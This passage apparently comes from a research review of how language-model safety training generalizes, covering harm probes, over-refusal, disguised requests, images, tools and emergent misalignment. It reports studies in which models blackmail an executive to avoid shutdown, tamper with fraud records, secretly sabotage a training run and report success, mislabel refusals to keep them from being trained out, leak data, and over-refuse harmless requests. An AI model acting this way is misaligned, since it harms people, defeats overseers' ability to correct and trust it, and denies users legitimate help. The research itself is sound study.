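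*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. A probe could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve this. Post-training did change how much more strongly later computation favored refusal tokens for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time, contributed more to this difference in all 18 pairs.

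Weng and colleagues also found both kinds of failure on disguised requests. Some disguises weakened the harm signal, while others left more of it intact, but models still rarely refused. For harmless requests, their results complicate Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that models refuse some prompts they register as harmless. Harmless prompts that a model refused had higher harm scores than ones it answered, though still lower than harmful prompts. The two findings are compatible, because a score can rise without crossing the threshold, but they suggest that some over-refusal starts with the model overestimating a prompt's harm.

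### What the harm signal detects

The "harm signal" that a probe detects might itself be a surface cue, such as alarming words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, and concludes that the probes mostly learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes with classifiers that saw only the text and got a more mixed result. Each test held out a group of *XSTest* prompts that share the same alarming words and trained on the rest. Probes on four base models beat the text classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so the activations contained information about harm that word counts did not capture. On prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and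 the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The models seem to represent harm and the appearance of harm together, and a simple probe doesn't fully separate them.

### From image classifiers to pretrained models

An image classifier trained from scratch on pictures of cows on grass may never learn what a cow is, because it can fit its training data without doing so. Both Weng and colleagues and Tsatsos found that base language models already have some representation of harm, so safety training only has to connect refusal to that representation. This should make the intended rule easier to learn than in the image case, so we need to explain why training would connect refusal to a surface cue instead.

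The two-rule example suggests that a model can have the concept and still rely on the cue if it represents the cue more strongly and the data rarely separates the two. Ordinary SFT also scores only the reply, so the model can use any internal feature that predicts the right reply. The data alone doesn't determine which feature it uses, since identical fine-tuning data can produce different values in different models, as a later section describes.

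Chua and colleagues tried to create the connection directly. Their method trains the model to raise both the harm signal and the refusal signal on harmful prompts, and to raise neither on harmless ones. They compared it with ordinary SFT on the same prompts. The first two columns average results across the four disguises, and the last two show refusals of harmless *XSTest* prompts.

| Training | Llama, harmful compliance | Qwen, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, over-refusal |
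|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 63.2% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 15.7% | 25.7% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| Signals tied together | 9.2% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Ordinary SFT reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other, as we would expect if the model had become more sensitive to a cue. Tying the signals together reduced both, so the models had evidently represented the difference between these prompts well enough to act on it. But unlike ordinary SFT, this method also penalized changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, which could explain part of the lower over-refusal.

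It also worked poorly where the harm signal was weak, because better refusal training can't make up for a failure to detect harm. One disguise produced activations much like those for harmless prompts, and Llama's compliance with prompts that used it fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 percent.

Reliance on alarming words can't explain every failure to refuse. When Rodríguez and colleagues added tools, refusals fell sharply even though the wording of the requests stayed the same. A harm direction they computed from the chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present (AUC 0.76 to 0.91). If a shortcut was responsible, the cue must have been something about the chat setting.

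### Larger models and reasoning

Better models might rely less on surface cues because they represent harm more accurately. Consistent with this, models now score near the ceiling on older over-refusal tests, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But developers have known about these tests for years and may have trained on similar prompts. Progress is also uneven. On cybersecurity coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones, as would a model that had only become more cautious.

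Disguised requests can also work better on larger models. On the disguise that Chua and colleagues' method handled worst, Llama-3.1-70B complied 68.8 percent of the time before any added training, compared with 35.0 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version. They attribute the difference to the larger model's better understanding of such prompts, much as Wei and colleagues predicted in 2023.

Evidence that reasoning helps is also weak. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and extended reasoning raised the rate. Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness in the activations of six reasoning models throughout the reasoning, but strong support for refusal appeared only at the start of the answer, whether or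 not the model reasoned first.

None of these comparisons isolates the use of cues. To do that, researchers could give models of several sizes prompts from all four cells of the two-rule table and calculate

$$\text{cue effect} = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless, alarming}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless, calm})$$

$$\text{harm effect} = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful, calm}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless, calm})$$

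A model that follows the word rule would have a cue effect near 1 and a harm effect near 0, and a model that follows the harm rule would have the reverse. A change in general caution could still move both numbers. The calm harmless prompts would reveal that change only if they were close enough in topic to the harmful ones.

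## From chat training to long conversations, images and agents

In a typical example of safety training, a user types a harmful request and the assistant declines it. Long conversations, images and tools each change a different part of this exchange. A model that won't reveal patients' diagnoses in a short chat might reveal them at the end of a long conversation, when the request is in a photograph of a note, or when the model can search the hospital's files.

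### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the output is still text, but the input includes everything the user and the model have said so far, and what the user wants may not be clear from any single message.

More turns also give a model more chances to fail, just as repeated trials do. If each turn has an independent 5 percent chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a five-turn conversation is 23 percent, even though the model is as safe on the fifth turn as on the first. A higher overall chance of failure in longer conversations is therefore evidence of failed generalization only if the chance at each turn rises. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains multimodal models for safety over several turns, makes this per-turn chance, or "hazard rate", one of its research questions.

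Some benchmarks score each turn separately, so a drop in later scores can't be explained by longer conversations giving models more chances to fail. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Scores for models specialized in medicine fell below 4.0 by the third turn. However, the later messages differ from the first one, so they may be harder to handle.

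*SafeMT* (2025) comes closer to a matched comparison because it includes both single harmful questions about an image and dialogues of various lengths. For all the models, harmful responses generally increased with the number of turns, and for many, two turns were enough to cause a clear increase. The models were also more likely to give a harmful response after describing a sensitive image in their own words, which resembles the tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Reminding the models of safety policies during the dialogue helped, so they could still apply policies they had otherwise overlooked.

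A model that becomes more forthcoming during a conversation may be responding appropriately. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on questions that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. Without knowing the purpose, the models met between 10.5 and 37.6 percent of the user's need for information on the first turn. When the user stated the purpose at the start, they met between 25.1 and 72.1 percent. Thirteen of the models had given even more information by the end when the user instead explained the purpose over several turns. The purpose was the same in both cases, so conversation seems to make models more open in general, including when openness is appropriate. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the others.

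Safety training can reduce failures in conversation too, though some remain. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether its training generalizes to conversations, using ones that slowly build toward a harmful goal. The original reasoning models responded harmfully 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.5 and 22.5 percent after two existing kinds of safety training and 15 percent after the paper's own method.

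The evidence on conversations is less consistent than the number of benchmarks suggests. *MultiBreak* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks as either small extensions of single-message datasets or synthetic collections with limited coverage. *TRACE* (2026), which trains on single exchanges and tests on conversations, cites *MultiBreak* and another benchmark as confirming that safety on each turn doesn't ensure safety over a whole conversation. Laban and Hayashi found that performance on ordinary tasks also declines in conversation, so some of the decline may have little to do with safety.

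### Images

A vision-language model has a module that turns an image into activations, which the language model processes together with the text's activations. Developers can add such a module to a language model that has already had safety training on text. The output is still text, so only the input changes. The image may accompany a typed request or contain the harmful content itself.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) varied the two separately in ten models. Refusal rates, shown in the table, differed widely between models.

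| Harmful content | Accompanying text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Typed request, with or without an image | The request itself | Above 90% in every condition for 5 of 10 models |
| Words shown in an image | Neutral prompt | 61–100% |
| Natural image | Neutral prompt | 10–93% |
| Words shown in an image | Harmless question | 10–60% |
| Natural image | Harmless question | Below 26% for 9 of 10 models |

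Adding an image to a typed request, even a harmful image, mostly did not stop the models from refusing. One exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose refusal rate fell from 90.7 to 76.9 percent when a harmful image came with the request. The models also refused many requests in which harmful words were shown in an image. According to the paper, the models read the words, which then trigger the same safety behavior as typed text. Natural images triggered this behavior much less reliably.

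The low rates in the last row aren't all mistakes, because it can be fine to answer a harmless question about a disturbing photograph. The rows with a neutral prompt are a better comparison, and there refusal seems to carry over well to words presented in a new way, but less well to harm that isn't expressed in words.

A second study, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), found almost complete transfer for InternVL3-8B. The same harmful requests got past the model 3 percent of the time as text and 6 percent of the time as images. The study mainly examines the separate filters that developers place around models. One text-only filter blocked 81 of 100 typed requests and none of those in images. With another text-only filter, 91 of the 100 responses to images were refusals, but the filter had blocked nothing and all 91 came from the model. A test that scored only the final response would have wrongly attributed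 them to the filter. A filter's blocks can also be mistaken for the model's refusals. If the filter blocks most harmful requests in text but stops working on images, the model will seem to have lost a behavior it never had.

Attaching an image can also change whether a model refuses a request. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) kept the request fixed and found that refusal depended on whether an image was attached and on irrelevant properties of the image. This resembles the shortcuts in the previous section, because the image didn't change what the user was asking for.

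So text-only safety training seems to transfer partially after a developer adds vision. *VLM-Guard* (2025) is more pessimistic and describes text safety as easily undermined. It attributes the problem to a gap between the activations for images and those for text, which blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. On this account, the model partly fails to recognize the harm. But the high refusal rates for typed requests and for words in images show that the loss isn't general. (InternVL3-8B would be stronger evidence of transfer if we knew that its safety training contained no images.)

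Combining images with conversation remains difficult for newer models. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe dialogues about the same scenes to test whether a model responds to the danger or just to the topic. Both open and proprietary models were often too cooperative in the unsafe dialogues or too cautious in the safe ones. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.06 to 0.51 percent in one set of tests when images replaced text, but this difference is too small to deserve much weight.

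### Tools

Giving a model tools adds tool descriptions and whatever the tools return, such as files and emails, to its input. Its output then includes actions, often over many steps. The agent can also come across an opportunity for harm while doing an ordinary task, even if the user never asks for anything harmful.

Cartagena and Teixeira summarize the early comparisons. AgentHarm, the benchmark that Rodríguez and colleagues later used, found models "surprisingly compliant" with harmful requests to agents. In another study, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors, although it refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the browser test, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the browser from that of the wording. These experiments used models that developers have since replaced.

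The staged comparison by Rodríguez and colleagues separates these effects better. Listing the tools while still asking for an answer in words accounted for 35 to 88 percent of the total drop in refusals when the system prompt encouraged tool calls, and 23 to 62 percent when it didn't. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, refusals fell from 89.2 percent in conversation to 71.5 percent with the tools listed and 60.7 percent with an instruction to use them.

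Refusal rates also dropped most for requests with the weakest internal harm signal. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, the rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

### The 2025 blackmail study

All these tests start from a harmful request. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of what models do when nobody asks them to cause harm. Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated companies as email agents. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from company emails that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude threatened to send details of the affair to the executive's wife and the company's board unless he canceled the shutdown planned for 5 p.m. that day.

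Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports blackmail rates for five of the models: 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. According to The Decoder, these figures come from a text-only version of the test. If so, the behavior can occur without a working email system.

In other scenarios, models could leak secret plans to a competitor, and every model did so at least sometimes. In the most extreme scenario, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Most models did this in at least some versions of the scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived".

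In other versions of the scenario, many models still chose blackmail when the company was replacing them only for performance reasons. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the harmful behavior but did not end it. Behavior was mostly safe only when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict between its goal and the company's.

The rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone in real use. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real agent would usually have other options. They also tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it judged the situation to be real than when it suspected a test, so the artificial setting doesn't obviously exaggerate the problem.

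The study is also limited as evidence about generalization because its scenario changed more than the format of a request. The models would normally refuse harmful requests in chat, but the scenario added a goal, a threat and a shortage of alternatives all at once, and any of these could have led them to blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic later traced much of the behavior to a gap in its training data, as mentioned in the first section, and has since reported substantial progress on the original test.

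### Case studies from 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In most tests, they ran each scenario 20 times per model and had another model classify the results.

In one scenario, a founder who is closing his startup asks an agent to help with the paperwork. The files show a $35,000 payment to him, which he later asks the agent to remove from the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each, and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

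In another, an agent works in an AI lab where the project lead has overruled its objection to a planned training run that would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 cases and hid what it had done in 11 of them, for example by replacing the data for the procedure with zeros and then reporting a successful run. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 cases. But many of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 cases.

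A third test needed only one exchange. Another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and the tested model had to label whether the other model had complied. Some prompts included a warning that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train future models out of such refusals. With this warning, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls, compared with 16.7 percent when the prompt reversed the consequences of the labels. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4 and 3.3 percent. Models from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1.1 to 14.4 percent of calls with the warning, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to consider important. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model then declined to give a label.

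In the fourth scenario, an agent believes its company is publishing misleading safety results. Agents rarely sent confidential information outside the company themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of 20 runs, six other models did so once each, and the remaining six never did. In the main example, Claude Opus 4.5 instead gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question about the results. She posted the question in a channel shared with researchers at other labs.

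These rates aren't a valid ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and refined each scenario against particular models. Some models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test, its blackmail rate in the original 2025 scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) also found failures like those in the fraud scenario. It tested 16 recent models as company agents, and most suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits, though some resisted. In 2026, agents also acted outside their authorized scope in real systems, but we can't isolate a cause from incidents like these.

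Only some of the four case studies support the claim that value-driven behavior generalizes narrowly. Tampering with records to hide fraud fits the claim well. But a model that sabotages a training run because it objects to the run is acting on a value, and so is one that mislabels a refusal in order to protect that refusal. In both cases, a concern about harm seems to have carried over to the new setting, while the habit of declining openly did not. It may be more useful to ask which trained behaviors carry over than whether "alignment" as a whole does.

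### Four explanations of a failed transfer

When a model refuses harmful requests in chat but causes harm in another setting, its training may not have covered that setting. Alternatively, the model might have put a goal ahead of avoiding harm, failed to notice the harm, or become less capable in general. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
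|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Add training examples from the new setting, or equally many from chat | Examples from the new setting help much more |
| Task pressure | Add a conflicting goal in both settings | Harmful behavior rises about equally in both |
| Failure to notice harm | Have the model judge the situation, or point out the harm | Its judgments get worse in the new setting, or pointing out the harm restores good behavior |
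| Loss of general ability | Put similar harmless tasks through the same change | Performance on them falls about as much |

The most careful comparison for task pressure is in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* by Jaipersaud and Creager (2026). They gave Qwen2.5-32B conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by causing harm, and presented the same conflicts in several forms, from a choice between two stated options to a simulated mailbox where the model had to use tools to find the facts.

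In the simplest form, the model chose harm more readily when the goal was more important and less readily when the harm was more severe. These two factors explained over half of the variation in held-out conflicts. Pressure from a goal can therefore lead to harmful choices even without tools or long tasks, much as we would expect from Wei and colleagues' "competing objectives."

But with the conflict held fixed, the model took the harmful action more often when it had to reply with a tool call than when it could reply in free text, so pressure from the goal alone can't explain the difference.

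Having to discover the facts had the opposite effect and lowered the rate of harmful actions. To see why, Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{resolved}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{resolved})$$

A run is resolved if the model either takes the harmful action or refuses it. Suppose that in a simple test a model takes the harmful action in 30 of 100 runs and refuses in the other 70. In the mailbox, it takes the harmful action in 8 runs, refuses in 12 and never reaches a decision in 80. The harmful rate falls from 30 to 8 percent overall, but rises from 30 to 40 percent among resolved runs. In the actual agentic tests, low harmful rates came mostly from runs that reached no decision. A more capable agent that finished more of these runs could therefore do more harm without any change in its preferences.

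Two papers describe how to test the effects of pressure in longer tasks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes three sources of pressure: scarce time or money, tools that keep failing, and urgent or emotional users. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) adds pressure to existing benchmarks by making some tasks impossible without breaking a rule, and counts a justified refusal as a success. Its hypothesis is that agents treat refusal as failure. Training that rewards only completed tasks could teach them to do this, but changing the prompts can't show whether it did. Testing that would require training copies of a model with different rewards.

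The evidence on whether models notice harm is mixed. Lynch and colleagues concluded that models that complied with harmful requests had generally failed to detect the harm, whereas models that acted against their users had recognized it. In one run, GPT-5.5 read the record of the founder's payment and a lawyer's instruction not to notify investors yet, but helped the founder without mentioning any problem. In another run of the same scenario, it identified the problem and refused. The model evidently has the knowledge to recognize this kind of fraud but doesn't always apply it unprompted.

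This counts as a failure of behavior, not of value knowledge. But asking a model about harm is a strong hint, so an agent that calls its action unethical when questioned afterwards, as most did in the study by Li, Fung and colleagues, may not have considered whether it was unethical while working. Examining internal activations avoids this problem. Rodríguez and colleagues could still read harmfulness from them when tools were present, so in that experiment the information was available before the model acted.

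Gupta and colleagues also tested reminders by adding safety instructions to the system prompt. The share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma-3-27B and from 37 to 11 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B. Models that improve this much must have been able to behave safely with tools. The instructions may have drawn attention to the harm or made the models more cautious about everything. The effect of restoring the internal refusal signal to its level in chat was similarly ambiguous, because it prevented unsafe calls mostly by preventing any call.

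Loss of general ability is a poor explanation for more harm from agents, since a model that can't use tools will rarely do damage with them. Loss of ability can also make a model look safer than it is. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls in the same study, but it called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. In long conversations, loss of ability is a more plausible explanation, because a model that loses track of the user's instructions may also lose track of a safety policy.

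Missing coverage is the hardest explanation for outside researchers to test, because they seldom know what a model's training contained. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effect of tools comes from pretraining, safety training, tool-use training or some combination. Only retraining can settle the question, and Anthropic's experiments on Claude, described in a later section, come closest.

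## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behavior broadly

Trained behavior can also generalize much more broadly than intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. This makes it harder to explain narrow generalization by the small size of the training data or the weight change.

### The insecure-code experiment

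Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. Then they asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers advocated eradicating humanity, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or told users to electrocute themselves.

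On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect also appeared in open-weight models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

In one control, the user said the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model didn't become broadly misaligned. So the flaws alone can't explain the effect, and what they imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

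In another control, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger, and the trained model was misaligned only when the trigger appeared. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, got a similar result by training on 500 malicious replies to requests with a trigger and 500 good replies to the same requests without it. A behavior can therefore extend across many topics and still depend on a shortcut, in this case a surface cue.

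Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other topics, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For each topic, they generated 6,000 requests with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, a model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

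A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on damaging an existing tendency to refuse. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), affected models can still refuse direct harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't require examples written by a misbehaving model.

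### A harmful character learned in pretraining

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad replies strengthens the malicious ones. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text and got 2.1 million features. They then tested the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on wrong answers.

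The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several other influential features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

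Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found related directions, which they call persona vectors, by comparing a model's activations under system prompts that told it to be evil or kind. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models along these directions.

A small calculation illustrates how a narrow dataset could favor a general character. Suppose a model initially gives 99.9 percent of the weight to a conscientious assistant and 0.1 percent to a malicious one. Suppose also that the conscientious assistant would write a particular piece of insecure code with probability 0.02 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. If training worked like updating on evidence, each such example would multiply the odds of the malicious character by 25, so after $n$ examples they would be

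$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 25^n$$

After three examples, the malicious assistant would be ahead by about 16 to 1. A character who is malicious only about code might start out a thousandth as likely as the malicious assistant. Both predict the insecure code equally well, so that ratio stays the same however many examples follow. If the user needs the code for a class, a conscientious assistant would write it too, so the examples favor neither the conscientious assistant nor the malicious one, as in the control.

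Real training doesn't literally update probabilities over characters, but experiments support the role of surprise. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behavior, which makes it less surprising, and models trained this way show less emergent misalignment.

Su and colleagues tested the character explanation by fine-tuning two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on replies from an assistant instructed to be evil. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on the incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues. Unlike those models, they also kept nearly all their accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so damaged knowledge probably did not cause the misalignment. But the evil assistant's replies show bad intent directly, which makes their broad effect less surprising. The incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment in these experiments,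 although similar data had a large effect on GPT-4o.

### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained models to give bad medical advice without changing their other behavior, by adding a penalty based on KL divergence that discouraged changes elsewhere. They found that the general solution, in which behavior also changes outside medicine, was easier to reach, as measured by efficiency (how much a weight change of a given size improves the fit to the training data) and stability (how well the solution survives small disturbances).

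To see how a general solution can be more efficient, suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 for any request for advice. The second is 0.5 for medical requests and 0 for others. If training has to raise the sum to 1 on medical requests, the weights must satisfy

$$w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 = 1$$

The smallest weights that do this are $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, which also raise the tendency to give harmful advice on every other topic to 0.8. Setting $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$ would confine the change to medicine, but that change is about 2.2 times as large, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Ordinary training on medical examples doesn't favor the larger change because it doesn't penalize effects on other topics. Adding such a penalty would favor it.

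Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that the weight change can be as small as a rank-one adapter on a single matrix of a 14-billion-parameter model. A rank-one update can affect every input, as the earlier calculation showed. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of Turner's results, models of this size could reach 40 percent misaligned answers while 99 percent of their answers remained coherent.

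In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by changing the learning rate schedule while training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. This fits the finding that general solutions are easier to reach, though varying the schedule is a limited way to search for narrow ones.

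### Similarity to the training data

A general solution needn't affect all questions equally. In the two-feature example, a request that has only half of the first feature would receive half of the effect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether similarity to the training data predicts where misalignment appears. They recorded the original model's activations for each training prompt and averaged them to get a center $\mu$. For a new prompt with activations $x$, they measured the distance

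$$d = 1 - \frac{x \cdot \mu}{\|x\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

They then scored how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were on 822 prompts that could plausibly draw harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the answer's evil score averaged −0.73, so models misbehaved more on prompts closer to the training data. The correlation was close to zero before fine-tuning.

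The figure overstates how well one could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. The relationship held across many layers, however. Zhang and colleagues used a different method on individual questions and predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, for example as a function that returns the wrong answer about whether someone can donate blood, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions, with an average difference of 52.5 percent. Most evaluation questions resemble requests for advice, so this result fits the idea that fine-tuning has more effect on prompts similar to the training data.

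These results complicate the idea of a single harmful character. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different harmful datasets share nearly the same direction of misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in an Olmo model, but the average was −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports some overlap of another kind. Three of the five most important attention-head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model.

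Li and colleagues also found that the effect of prompting a model to be evil doesn't depend on distance, and they conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona. Their result rules out a switch that affects all prompts equally, but fine-tuning might still strengthen a harmful character that becomes active mainly on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues found several relevant features and different patterns of misbehavior for insecure code and bad advice, so their evidence doesn't require a single uniform persona.

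### Matched benign controls

In much of this research, researchers use another model to count misaligned answers to a few questions. Rescoring the same answers with a different judge model or threshold can substantially change the result. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and the judge may then misclassify confused answers as malicious.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,202 test items to deal with these problems. The items cover eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and excluded test items on the same topic as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matched control models on the same prompts with good replies. Two judges from different developers scored the answers, and separate tests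 measured capability.

If a model shows a bad behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they score the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This is the increase in the misbehavior rate after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A rise from 10 to 55 percent and a rise from 50 to 75 percent both give 0.5.

Averaged over the datasets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. The controls scored close to zero, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the wording of the test prompts can explain the larger scores. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of capability, which may account for part of its score, but Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 with a loss of only 1.7 points. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero because its architecture is unusual and the adapters changed the attention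 mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers.

Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but it made the models more discriminatory, with a score of 0.18. Training on wrong math answers also left the original measure at zero, but gave a deception score of 0.31. A single rate can therefore miss broad effects as well as exaggerate them. The study trained each combination only once, so its margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

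### Few examples and small updates

Emergent misalignment shows that even a small dataset or a small weight change can have broad effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found broad side effects with even less data. They tested 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and overconfidence, in three models, using prompts, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on 50 examples per trait. The other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the target trait.

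Such broad effects from so few examples fit the "pointing" reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The persona explanation adds that post-training may point the model to an entire character, including many behaviors absent from the post-training data.

This is weaker evidence against the view that post-trained behavior is often narrow, because a change can reach many topics and still be weak or absent on most questions about them. Even in the original experiment, about four in five answers to the selected questions weren't misaligned. The effect also varies by question. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's average harmlessness scores on individual questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100.

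Some of the broad change may instead be a return to earlier behavior. If fine-tuning on almost anything weakens post-training, the model will drift toward its pretraining prior, and the resulting misbehavior would be evidence that post-trained behavior persists poorly. Hunter and colleagues found such a drift in Qwen3.5-9B. Training on unrelated traits tended to make it show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests. Across traits, the average shift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base and post-trained versions.

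Experiments with human-written text also support this objection. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted and lowest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. Both sets of answers made the models broadly misaligned, but the lowest-voted answers had a stronger effect. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment and some incoherence after fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless human-written text.

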